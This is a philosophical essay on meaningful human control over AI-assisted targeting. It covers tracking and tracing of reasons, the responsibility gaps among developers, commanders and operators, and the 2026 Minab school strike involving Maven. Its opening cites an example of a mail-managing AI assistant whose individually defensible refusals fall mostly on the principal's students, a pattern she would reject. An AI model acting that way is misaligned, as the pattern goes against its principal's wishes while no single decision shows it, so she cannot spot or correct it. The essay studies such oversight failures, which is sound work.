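In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) state the general point that proximal tracking "can be impeccable while distal tracking fails". They are writing about software agents that carry out long tasks, and their example is an assistant that manages a research leader's mail. She has good grounds to decline each meeting that it declines. Over a week, though, most of the refusals fall on her students, who tend to write at short notice. She would reject that pattern if she saw it, but it isn't visible in any single decision.

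The same could happen on the invented crew's road. Suppose the commander wants the enemy's trucks stopped but also needs the road clear on Friday, when buses will evacuate a town. From Monday to Thursday the operator confirms twelve boxes, each around an army truck that is a lawful target, and refuses every wrong box. Operator discrimination is a perfect 1. By Thursday night twelve wrecks block the road and the buses can't leave. The commander had a strong reason to stop after a few strikes, but that reason couldn't affect any of the strikes because the screen showed one truck at a time.

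Few experiments have examined this kind of failure. George and colleagues acknowledge that, depending on its design, an automated car may respond more to people higher up the chain than to its driver, but their simulator study measured only the driver's side. Tests of operators with planted boxes likewise measure only the operator's side. To find out whether strikes follow the commander's plan, researchers would have to change the plan halfway through an exercise and see whether the strikes change too.

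### When the reasons conflict

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give an example of a design rule in which the system responds to a proximal reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distal one, and follows the most proximal of the reasons that remain. They illustrate the rule with two invented drivers on a foggy night. Lucy distrusts the autopilot and steers herself, and the car lets her. When a wreck appears in her lane, the car swerves around it, because her plan to get home safely overrides her intention to keep going straight. John reaches the same place on autopilot, sees the accident and tries to accelerate away. The car disconnects the pedals and steering wheel, pulls over and tells him to help, because his legal duty to the victims overrides his wish to go home.

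In a weapon, this rule is attractive when an operator approves strikes too readily. If an operator who has just lost a friend confirms a strike on a civilian car, the commander's order not to hit civilian cars should block it.

The rule can give an alarming result when an operator refuses a strike. Suppose the commander has ordered the crew to stop every truck, and the operator refuses to strike one because the people in it are surrendering. The law is more distal than the order, so the refusal should stand. But the system can reach that result only if it contains the law in some form that applies to the case. If the commander's order is the only distal reason in the software, the rule favours the order over the operator's reluctance, and a drone built like John's car would strike.

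Distance from the act is therefore a poor measure of authority. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't claim otherwise. They say that designers could adopt a different rule and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should follow. For strikes, it seems better to let a more distal reason block an approval but let nothing override a refusal. Click-to-confirm weapons already protect refusals this way, since they don't strike without a click. The drawback is that an operator who refuses out of fear or confusion may let the launcher go on firing.

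### What moves people and what counts

Another dispute concerns what a reason is. Veluwenkamp (2022) separates motivating reasons from normative ones. A motivating reason is what someone acts on, usually described as a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and she doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. People can also know the facts and fail to see that they matter.

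The distinction between motivating and normative reasons differs from the one between proximal and distal reasons. An operator's wish to hit this truck is proximal and a commander's wish to take the town is distal, but both are motivating reasons. Normative reasons can also be proximal, like the presence of a child beside the truck, or distal, like the town's need for an open road.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which fits the motivating reading. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because the theory of responsibility behind the account needs normative reasons. People with an irresistible addiction act on motivating reasons, since they want the drug and believe that taking it will satisfy them. But Fischer and Ravizza hold that these people lack control, because they can't act on the good reasons to stop. On their account, then, responding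 to one's own desires isn't enough for control.

The choice between these readings changes the verdict on several strikes.

| Case | Does the strike follow motivating reasons? | Does it follow normative reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator mistakes a bread van for an army truck and confirms it | Yes | No |
| Soldiers surrender beside their truck and nobody notices | Yes | No |
| Soldiers surrender after the link fails and the operator wants to stop | Not the operator's | No |
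| A commander knowingly orders an unlawful attack | Yes | Depends on what one examines |

On the motivating reading, the click tracks the operator's reasons fairly well. It carries out the operator's intention about a box, and fails mainly when the operator wants something other than yes or no, or wants it too late. On the normative reading, what is actually in front of the drone matters, so the click's tracking depends on the facts that reach the operator. It also depends on whether operators notice errors, which the motivating reading could ignore.

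The last row is awkward for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who hold that such an attack satisfies the tracking condition because the weapon follows the commander's wrong reasons. On this reading, tracking concerns motivating reasons. If it required the strike to follow normative reasons, the commander's attack would fail the condition, which seems absurd when the commander is so plainly to blame.

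Veluwenkamp's summary of Fischer and Ravizza suggests a solution, though he doesn't apply it to this case. They ask whether a decision process recognises the relevant reasons in many circumstances and acts on some of them in some circumstances. The commander knew the reasons against the attack and could have acted on them. A process that includes this commander can therefore be responsive to normative reasons even when the commander ignores them, unlike a process in which nobody could see the surrender.

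The normative reading also weakens the answer from distal reasons. If a soldier's surrender is a fact that counts against attacking him, it counts whether or not the commander thought of it when planning. So a strike can follow the commander's intentions without following the reasons that applied. But this reading gives the operator no special status. A commander who has properly closed the road still doesn't need the click, because the strikes then respond to the facts that matter.

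Veluwenkamp finds a difficulty in his own reading. Some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, hold that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone in the same circumstances. On such a theory, a child beside the truck is a reason for the operator, the commander and the programmer alike. Tracking that reason can't show which of them is responsible if the drone strikes. He sees three options:

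- Deny that all reasons are shared in this way, which means rejecting some widely held moral theories.
- Return to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, and find some other justification for the account.
- Stop using tracking to assign responsibility, and leave that job to the tracing condition alone.

He considers the last one the most plausible. Baum and colleagues offer another answer, based on roles. A general reason becomes a particular person's responsibility through the position they hold, as a supervisor has duties to her own students. In a drone unit, checking the box would fall to the operator and clearing the road to the commander. Baum and colleagues accept that their answer applies only where the reasons belong to someone's role. If nobody's role includes watching for surrender, the soldiers' surrender still counts against the strike, but the roles don't determine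 who should have acted on it.

### Letting more reasons through

The most direct fix is a working way to abort the strike. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which proposes replacing the concept of control with command, lists the ability to change the system's settings, switch it off or stop it from engaging a particular target as requirements for control. But in the timing example, an abort button helps only if something changes within 4.5 seconds of the click. If a relay drone maintains the link until the attacking drone is 100 metres from the target, that window grows to 12.5 seconds and the time without a link falls from 12 seconds to 4. A person walks less than 6 metres in 4 seconds. The attacking drone also needs somewhere harmless to go after an abort.

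The tracking condition requires responsiveness that people can demonstrate and verify, so a unit should test whether the abort works under jamming. Examiners could order the drone to abort at random moments in trial flights and count how often it does. Some weapons can't be recalled, so human control over them depends entirely on what people do before launch.

A designer could also make the drone break off whenever the link fails. That would remove the blind seconds but defeat the purpose of the automatic approach, which crews bought to get through jamming. A less drastic version has the drone break off by itself if its detector finds a person near the truck during the last 300 metres. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that more automation can sometimes mean more human control if the added automation follows human reasons better, as it would here. If the detector mistakes a bush for a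 person, the crew loses a strike, which is usually acceptable. If it misses someone, the strike is no worse than it would have been without this feature.

The easiest way to track reasons that arise before the click is to let operators record why they refuse. A few extra buttons would do, such as "civilian", "protected or surrendering", "can't tell" and "wait". Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* recommends warning users of an algorithm when it is unreliable in the case at hand or when independent information contradicts its answer. The same distinction would be useful in operators' reports to the commander. Repeated "can't tell" refusals at dusk are a reason to stop flying at dusk. "Civilian", with a note that the truck belongs to a farm, is a reason to warn the other crews about that truck. "Protected or surrendering" should immediately put the vehicle off limits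 on every crew's screen, which would have prevented the second crew's strike. In the worked example with 220 boxes, the careful operator refused 50, and without recorded reasons the commander sees only the number of refusals.

Operators must also be able to use these buttons without being penalised. Longo warns that organisations turn their oversight duties into dashboard prompts and thresholds to confirm. People may then keep formal responsibility but lose any practical chance to interrupt, disagree or interpret the situation differently. If every "wait" leads to a complaint about lost targets, operators will soon stop pressing it.

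Baum and colleagues also propose that, before a system starts, people settle its purposes, what it may and may not do, the considerations that should guide unclear cases, and the conditions under which it hands a decision back. For the crew on the evacuation road, the commander could set a limit of three strikes, after which the software proposes nothing more until the commander has looked at the road. The plan for Friday could then influence the strikes in a way that no single confirmation box would allow. Baum and colleagues present such advance rules as a complement to intervention during the task, whereas the proposal in Breaking Defense does not.

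Limits on place and time are the most familiar rules of this kind. A white paper on automated vehicles from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF counts legislation and a vehicle's permitted operating conditions among the distal reasons that shape its behaviour. A drone's commander could limit permission to a set area and end it at a set hour. If the commander checked the road at noon and a market opens beside it at four, permission should end well before four.

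Such limits can also make up for the seconds without a link. A person can walk 28 metres in the 20 seconds between click and impact, so with the 10-metre danger zone the commander could forbid any click while someone is within 38 metres of the truck, or a few metres more if the video arrives late. An operator can check this on the screen before lock-on. If the crew can break off the strike until the link fails, they can keep watching for the first few seconds of the flight and do so if someone comes too close. For moving cars the limit would have to be about 288 metres, and on a road in normal use the operator could hardly ever click.

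## Tracing the strike to someone who understood it

Suppose the invented crew's drone destroys a truck that was delivering bread. The detector marked the truck as a military vehicle, the operator confirmed it, and the strike killed the driver. It is easy to find out who pressed the button, but the tracing condition also requires that someone understood, or could have understood, both the weapon and their own accountability for it. That person may be the operator or someone who never saw the truck.

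### Four people and a bread truck

Four people contributed to this strike. A developer trained the detector, a testing officer checked it before the army bought it, the commander set the area, threshold and pace, and the operator clicked. The detector is the one from the worked example, which has a false alarm rate of 5% for civilian objects overall but 80% for civilian trucks.

The developer has seen the 80% figure and put it in a technical annex. She assumes that officers decide where to fly and what to strike. The testing officer reported the 5% average, which met the contract, and considers his job done. The commander accepts that he answers for every strike on the road, but he has read only the average and thinks it holds for trucks too. The operator knows that any inquiry will start with whoever clicked, but nobody has told her when the detector fails.

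| Person | Understands what the system does? | Understands that others may rightly hold them to account? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | No, she thinks strikes are the officers' business |
| Testing officer | Only on average | Only for the purchase |
| Commander | No, he trusts the average | Yes |
| Operator | No | She expects blame, which isn't quite the same |

Different people understood the two things that mattered, and no one understood both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split, with programmers who know a machine's limits well but leave its use to commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the machine. They call the result a responsibility gap, even though nobody in the example means to misuse the weapon, because no single person meets the tracing condition.

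Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to prevent harm as well as to identify someone to blame afterwards, so they look for individuals who are both able and motivated to act. Although an army works as a team, it isn't enough for the developer to have the knowledge and the commander the responsibility. The developer had no reason to intervene, because she thought the decision belonged to someone else, and the commander had a reason but didn't know there was a problem. Pooling knowledge helps once the developer tells the commander about the trucks, because he then has both the knowledge and the responsibility himself.

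This gap is easier to close than the one philosophers first worried about. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, was concerned with learning machines whose makers and users may be unable to predict what the machines will do. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons, concluding that neither the programmer, the commander, nor the machine could fairly be blamed for a war crime. In the bread truck case, however, the decisive fact was in an annex, and one sentence from the developer to the commander would have been enough to close the gap.

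Commanders may need to know much more than that about some weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, of what a general should consider before using an autonomous drone. It covers the weapon's accuracy and explosive power compared with human-operated weapons, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the need for closer supervision, the staff's ability to switch it off, the chance that the enemy will tamper with the software, and the operators' training. The invented drone is simpler. Its commander mainly needs to know the error rates by type of object and light, the time operators need for a proper look, and the distance at which jamming cuts the link. Someone would have to write this information down, but it could fit on one page.

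### Logs, liability and the nearest person

A log might record that operator 17 confirmed a box at 14:32:08. That entry establishes whose action released the weapon, but it would look the same whether operator 17 examined the picture or approved every box all afternoon. Applying the tracing condition also requires knowing what the operator had learned about the detector, what the screen showed and how much time they had. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because the person pressing it may lack the information, the time or the ability to challenge the recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

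Legal liability can exist without tracing too. Strict liability requires little more than a causal connection, so a parliament could make manufacturers pay for every wrongful strike, whatever their staff knew. The driver's family would get compensation, which matters, but the payment would not show that anyone had understood the weapon. Conversely, a commander can meet both parts of the condition and never be tried because his government declines to prosecute him.

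Blame can also fall on someone simply because they were closest to what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside by crumpling in a crash. She argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, because the operator absorbs the blame for events over which they had little control. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and they had to take over when conditions were already difficult.

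A click-to-confirm operator can easily become a scapegoat. She is the last person to act, the log contains her name, and everyone else can truthfully say that a human made the final decision. Expecting blame doesn't by itself satisfy the second part of the tracing condition, which concerns *legitimate* reactions. She may correctly foresee that her superiors will blame her even if she has done nothing to deserve it.

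Amoroso and colleagues suspect the opposite mistake, in which officers approve proposals because they think they can blame the machine afterwards. Both mistakes can happen in one unit, where an officer feels protected by the software until an inquiry opens the log. It helps to ask whether the blame would look fair to someone who knew what the person had known and could have done. It probably would if an operator had learned that civilian trucks set off the detector and then confirmed the strike on the bread truck without looking, but it mostly wouldn't for the operator in the table.

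### How much understanding is enough?

Tracing requires only one person who understands the strike, and a good briefing could make the operator that person. Suppose the commander gets the developer's annex and spends an hour going through it with the crew. They learn that 40 of the last 220 boxes were wrong and that all 40 were civilian trucks. They also learn that the label describes a vehicle and not the people in it, and that they can't call off a strike in the last 300 metres. They know that they answer for what they confirm. The condition concerns what the system can do and what effects it may have, so this crew meets it on any sensible reading without needing to understand neural networks.

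The wording is more lenient than that, because it includes people who are "in the position to understand". An operator who received the annex and never opened it also meets the condition. This is sensible, because if only actual understanding counted, people could escape responsibility by staying ignorant. But the phrase can be read so broadly that it covers everyone, even an operator who has very little chance to understand because the army gives her a 400-page manual the night before a mission, with the figure for trucks on page 212, or one who has no chance because she asks for the error rates and is told they are secret.

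Van den Hoven's earlier work, which the 2018 paper draws on, helps to separate these cases. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, and in a split-second emergency pilots follow its instructions by default. A pilot may discover too late that the cockpit prevents him from doing what he ought to do, a situation van den Hoven calls being "locked in". The pilot can still be responsible for the collision if he could have checked his equipment beforehand, or had someone check it, but didn't. Pilots also depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them did the job badly and the pilot did nothing wrong, the responsibility traces to that person. Designers have to build the system so that users can check it without undue difficulty.

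By this standard, an operator is in a position to understand the detector if the information exists in a form she can use, she has time to take it in, and she can get an answer when she asks. Leaving the annex unopened counts against her if it was two pages long and had "trucks" in the heading, but a 400-page manual counts against whoever wrote it or gave it to her.

Even in this stricter version, the lenient reading accepts people whose chance to understand did nothing to protect the bread driver. The operator who left the annex unopened may deserve blame, but she confirmed the truck just as an ignorant operator would have. Whether someone could have found out is therefore a reasonable test of who is to blame after a strike, but a poor test of whether anybody was in control during it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the condition to answer both questions, which is perhaps why they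 also worry about commanders who don't perceive a system's actions as their own. An armed force that claims meaningful human control should aim for actual understanding, and a signed briefing sheet is little evidence of that. The force could test operators by showing them 30 boxes and asking which ones the detector probably got wrong.

A briefing also doesn't help if the operator has no time to use it. If a new box appears every two seconds, she can't examine each truck, whatever she learned in the briefing. She could refuse to fly or reject every truck, but if her superiors have made both options unrealistic, her understanding has no effect on her click. Whether the strike traces to anyone then depends on how she came to be in that position.

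### Responsibility for an earlier choice

Philosophers use the idea of tracing to explain responsibility despite this kind of incapacity. A drunk driver is too impaired to brake when a cyclist appears, but he was sober when he chose to drink, and his responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice.

A person may lack control at the moment of a weapon strike because of something someone else did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm's discussion of a well-known story. A captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and says that all of them will be shot if he refuses. Jim makes the final choice, but Kamm traces responsibility to the captain, who left him only terrible options.

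Suppose the invented crew now has a commander who has read the test results. His operators reject 80% of the wrong boxes when they have 30 seconds per box, and none when they have two seconds. He expects about 40 of the 220 boxes to be wrong. Reviewing all 220 at 30 seconds each would take 110 minutes and lead to about 8 strikes on civilian trucks, while two seconds each would take just over seven minutes and lead to about 40. He wants to finish before the enemy moves its air defences, so he orders the faster pace, and the operators confirm every box.

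No operator meaningfully decided any of these strikes, but the commander understood how the detector would behave and how the pace would affect the people checking it. He also knew that others could rightly hold him to account, and he accepted 32 more strikes on civilian trucks to save about an hour and 43 minutes. Tracing requires one person who understands both the system's effects and their own accountability. The commander understood both, so the condition can hold even when every operator is rubber-stamping.

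This resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's case of the commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack. The commander who sets the two-second pace is less ruthless, since he would prefer to spare the trucks, but he knew the harm it would cause and accepted it. If knowledge makes the unlawful attack traceable to the first commander, it also makes these strikes traceable to the second.

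He does better on tracing than a well-meaning commander who never asked about the error rate, which may seem perverse. Meeting the condition means only that there is someone others can fairly blame, not that he deserves credit. There is no such person when everyone was careless in a different way.

The argument shows nothing about tracking, which meaningful human control also requires. The unlawful attack at least follows its commander's reasons, but nobody in the invented unit wants to hit bread trucks, so it is hard to describe those strikes as responsive to anyone's reasons. The argument also assumes that the commander was free to choose the pace. If headquarters set it and threatened to replace anyone who slowed down, he is closer to Jim than to the captain, and we should ask what headquarters knew. Tracing the strikes to him also doesn't clear the operators. An operator who could safely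 have slowed down and didn't bother is partly to blame too.

### Could anyone have foreseen it?

The drunk driver is an easy case because the harm was so predictable. Manuel Vargas, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote on the popularity of tracing, thinks philosophers rely too much on cases like that. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), he describes Jeff, who decides as a teenager to become a jerk because jerks seem to be popular. It works, and the habits stick. Years later, as a manager, Jeff has to lay people off, and he does it very rudely, without giving it a thought. Most people want to blame him. But if his rudeness comes from settled habits he no longer controls, his responsibility has to be traced to his choice as a teenager, and no 15-year-old could reasonably foresee how he would treat some employees decades later. Vargas concludes that in many ordinary cases we can't trace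 responsibility to an earlier moment when the person both had control and could see what would follow.

Weapons seem to offer many such cases. In one, the detector learned to associate dirt tracks with army vehicles. Its developer chose the training pictures perhaps years before the strike, and she could hardly have foreseen that shelling would force a bread truck onto a dirt track.

John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied to Vargas in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009). They think he describes the outcome in too much detail. Teenage Jeff couldn't foresee these layoffs, but he could foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and that may be enough. The drunk driver doesn't foresee a particular cyclist on a particular corner either. Likewise, the developer could foresee that the detector would make mistakes in places unlike those in her pictures.

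The reply works only if there is a limit on how general the description may be. Everyone who helps to build a weapon can foresee that it may kill somebody wrongly, and if that were enough, the people who made the drone's propellers would be responsible for the strike on the bread driver. One reasonable limit is that the person must have foreseen, or been able to foresee, the harm in enough detail to take a precaution against that kind of harm. The developer could have tested the detector on dirt tracks or warned buyers that she hadn't, but the only precaution open to the propeller makers was to stop making propellers.

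Given this limit, Vargas's objection applies most strongly to people who made their choices long ago and far from the battlefield, and least to the commander with the two-second pace. He knew roughly how many trucks his order would hit, and he could have prevented most of those strikes by giving his operators more time or telling them to leave trucks alone. The objection also weakens when the same mistake is repeated. A new kind of decoy may surprise everyone on Monday, but a commander who has seen Monday's footage can't claim surprise if he flies the same way on Tuesday.

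Sometimes the better reply is that no earlier choice is needed, because someone may have had enough control at the time, like an operator who had half a minute and could see bread crates in the back of the truck. Sometimes Vargas is right. If nobody could have foreseen a harm or noticed it at the time, there is no one to trace it to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept this, because their condition is meant to show which weapons and practices lead to harms with no culprit, not to find a culprit for every accident.

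### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Unlike the invented case, this one involved no drone crew and, as far as anyone has reported, no single person looking at a box. But people approved a strike based on information a system showed them, and that information was years out of date.

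The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, the elite wing of Iran's military. According to satellite analysis by Amnesty International, cited by Military Times, a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg story that ran in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of why American records didn't reflect these changes. In 2019 an intelligence analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site and wrote a remark in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the remark never reached commanders. Others looked at the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the record.

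The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering information by hand. In 2020, US government auditors said it could not meet current needs. Its replacement is years late, and MIDB is still the authoritative source under military doctrine for both targets and sites that forces must not strike. Bloomberg's sources added that at least two tools for recording remarks on imagery have historically had no connection to it, so other remarks may have failed to reach it in the same way.

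In the days before the war, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. The New Indian Express, retelling a later Bloomberg investigation, describes a proposed target passing through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders. They reportedly stayed confident throughout that the site was military. The command's civilian-harm team, which might have questioned this, had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Doctrine also gives commanders the option of target vetting, in which officials re-examine the intelligence and any new imagery. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it remains unclear whether anyone did this vetting.

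Counts of the dead differ. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157, including 123 children, while a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. Military Times also gives at least 168. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, an early report, gives at least 175. The Bloomberg story about the analyst gives nearly 200, though its estimate of 120 children is close to the UN mission's 123.

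#### What the software did

The known error was in a record that people had failed to update. No public evidence shows that a detection program also mistook an image of the school for a naval building, and even a detector with no false alarms would not have corrected the record.

Sources disagree about what else AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and ordinary human error was more probable. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also pointed to an intelligence error on the target list. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who thought the compound had probably been on a list of preselected targets for years. He added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake,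 because an internet search could have found the school.

Later reporting gives the software a bigger role. In September the Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), quoted officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry who listed overreliance on AI among several failures. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that, by their account, Maven recommended the site for the first day and some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted its recommendations too much. Some also expected Maven to notice when the underlying intelligence was out of date, according to The New Indian Express. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it isn't responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software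 was to blame. The company has reportedly since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

These accounts are partly compatible. People created the error, and the software may have passed it on faster and made it look more reliable. But the accounts rest almost entirely on anonymous sources, some of whom have an interest in who is blamed.

#### Who understood what

The analyst who wrote the 2019 remark understood something about the building but had no part in the decision seven years later. Commanders knew that they would answer for the strikes. Karen Gibson, a retired general who was once Central Command's director of intelligence, told a panel in March that responsibility would ultimately fall on a commander and not on "a machine or a software engineer". But a commander who believed that Maven caught outdated records misunderstood the system, and so failed the first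 part of the tracing condition unless he could reasonably have found out. Palantir's staff presumably knew what Maven didn't check, but the company regards the data as the military's concern. If that is the whole story, Minab repeats the bread truck case on a terrible scale, because the people who had the knowledge were not the people responsible for the strike.

The strike may also trace to a senior official. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the strike. If an official knew that the records were years out of date and that the target list depended on them, and chose not to have them checked, the strike traces to that choice much as the crash traces to the drinking. Vargas's objection would have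 little force, because the official didn't have to foresee this school, only that some of more than 1,000 buildings would have changed their use, and there were obvious precautions such as vetting and new satellite images. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Choosing between these accounts requires findings that the Pentagon hasn't published. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered the inquiry and put an Air Force general from outside the command in charge. It began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. They submitted their report in April. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart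 and Ali, 2026) covered a July demand for its release. The day after that demand, President Trump told Fox News he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the Pentagon's report was nearly complete. The United States still hadn't publicly accepted responsibility.

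In October Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date by the 26th, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections. *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a 22 November article on the Russian regional site 72news.ru that relayed The Atlantic's reporting, still listed the causes of the strike as undisclosed.

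In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci separate a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves blame, from a gap in public accountability, where citizens can't get an explanation from the officials who owe them one. The Minab strike certainly involves a gap in public accountability while the report stays unpublished, and it may or may not involve a gap in culpability. To settle whether anyone met both parts of the tracing condition, the report would have to cover who decided whether to vet the target list, what they had heard about the age of the records, and what they believed Maven would check.

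## How a click compares with firing an ordinary guided weapon

The missiles that hit the school in Minab were cruise missiles, a kind of guided weapon that armed forces have used for decades. Few people think guided weapons escape human control just because the person who fires one can't see the target. Defenders of click-to-confirm strikes can turn this into an objection:

1. A pilot who fires a radar-guided missile beyond visual range, or a gunner who fires at coordinates that someone else supplied, acts on a report they can't check by eye.
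2. They usually can't recall the shot.
3. These weapons are nevertheless under meaningful human control.
4. An operator who confirms a target box is in the same position in every way that matters for control.
5. So a click-to-confirm strike is under control too, and if the tracking and tracing conditions imply otherwise, they are too strict.

The operator may seem better placed than the gunner, because she usually has live video of the object while the gunner has only a set of numbers.

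### Shots that nobody can recall

The inability to recall a shot is a weak reason to treat a click differently from firing an ordinary weapon. Nobody can steer an ordinary shell after it leaves the gun. If it flies for 40 seconds, a person can walk 56 metres towards the target in that time, compared with about 17 metres during the 12 seconds without a link in the earlier timing example. An army that accepts the shell can't reject the drone for this reason alone. With both weapons, it should require a wider empty area around the target the longer nobody can intervene.

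Much artillery fire is under human control, but the gunner contributes little to that control. For example, an observer may see enemy trucks at the edge of a wood, and a commander may decide to attack them after checking what stands nearby. If the observer sends the coordinates of a farmhouse by mistake, the gunner will fire at the farmhouse. Taken alone, the gunner resembles a person who presses a button whenever a light goes on. The fire is under control because the observer and the commander would have sent different coordinates, or none, if the facts had been different.

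The comparison with artillery therefore supports the case for the click only when a person has identified the target, as an artillery observer would. Suppose scouts near the crew's road report six tanks heading south, and the operator confirms a box around a tank in that column. The comparison holds, because the detector mostly helps the drone find what people have already identified. If the detector then boxes a single truck that no scout has reported, clicking to confirm it approves a target that only software has identified, unless the operator can identify it herself.

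Ordinary guided weapons can also fail the conditions. According to published accounts of the Minab strike, the records described a military site, and the missiles would have hit whatever stood there. That strike did not track the facts, but a shell fired on a good observer's report does. Since the conditions separate good uses of guided weapons from bad ones, the objection gives little reason to think the conditions are too strict.

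### A position or a class

It is harder to defend the claim that the operator's position is the same, in every way that matters, as that of a pilot firing a guided missile. Radar measures an aircraft's position and speed, but the pilot still has to establish that it is an enemy aircraft, perhaps from an air controller's report, its route and its failure to answer an electronic identification signal. A detector also supplies a position, but it classifies the object as a military vehicle too, and the case for attacking depends largely on that classification.

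| Weapon | What the instrument reports | Who first identified the target | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell fired at coordinates | A position | An observer or planner | It lands beside the aim point |
| Radar-guided missile | Position and speed, sometimes type | The pilot or an air controller, from several sources | It hits an aircraft that someone misidentified |
| Drone with unaided marking | Nothing before lock-on | The pilot | It loses the target on the way |
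| Click-to-confirm drone | A position and a class | The detector | It hits the wrong object precisely |

Some older weapons also classify targets. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 relied on automatic identification. Wood (2026) notes in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that the Brimstone missile uses radar to check whether an object matches the profile of a tank. An officer has good reason to trust that match when firing into a tank battle, but not when firing near a building site. Such weapons need the same scrutiny as a detector, even if they are now ordinary.

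Errors of position are also easier to plan for than errors of class. Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aim point, and the errors follow the usual bell-shaped pattern in every direction. The share landing within *R* metres is 1 minus 0.5 raised to the power (*R*/50)², which is 94% within 100 metres and 99.8% within 150. If a commander makes sure there are no civilians within 150 metres plus the reach of the blast, only about one shell in 500 could land close enough to harm them.

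A detector has no such circle. If it marks a bread truck as a military vehicle, the drone hits that truck precisely, wherever it is on the road. The commander needs to know which kinds of object the detector confuses. In the worked example, all 40 false alarms are civilian trucks, so a commander who knows this can keep the drone away from roads that civilian trucks use. But if a detector responds to dirt tracks and the commander doesn't know it, the commander can't plan around the error. A detector's errors can become about as predictable as a gun's, but only if someone has tested it for particular kinds of mistake.

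### Who looked first, and how often

An artillery observer picks a target out of a whole scene before any instrument has labelled it, whereas a click-to-confirm operator sees the software's answer first. In the experiment with red and blue markers, people agreed with more than half of the wrong answers. An operator can still identify the target as well as an observer could by checking the box against a scout's report or seeing soldiers load ammunition into the truck, but not by only looking at whether the box seems plausible.

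The number of approvals also matters. For example, a pilot might fire six missiles on a two-hour patrol, while an operator at a command post approves 60 strikes an hour. If both are wrong 2% of the time, then over ten hours the pilot fires 30 missiles and makes fewer than one mistake on average, while the operator approves 600 strikes and makes 12. If news of a mistake takes half an hour to arrive, the pilot has fired one or two more missiles by then and the operator has approved 30 more strikes, possibly with the same error in many of them. Each of the operator's decisions may be as good as the pilot's, but the pilot's unit can respond to a mistake before repeating it many times.

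An officer confirming strikes by click can work much faster than a pilot. At the disputed 20 seconds per name from the Lavender reports, one officer could approve 180 names in an hour. A gun crew may fire more shells than that, though usually at a few targets that other people chose. A crew that flies one attack drone at a time is closer to the pilot, since it can't approve more than a few strikes an hour, so the difference in pace appears mainly at command posts.

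### Limits set in advance

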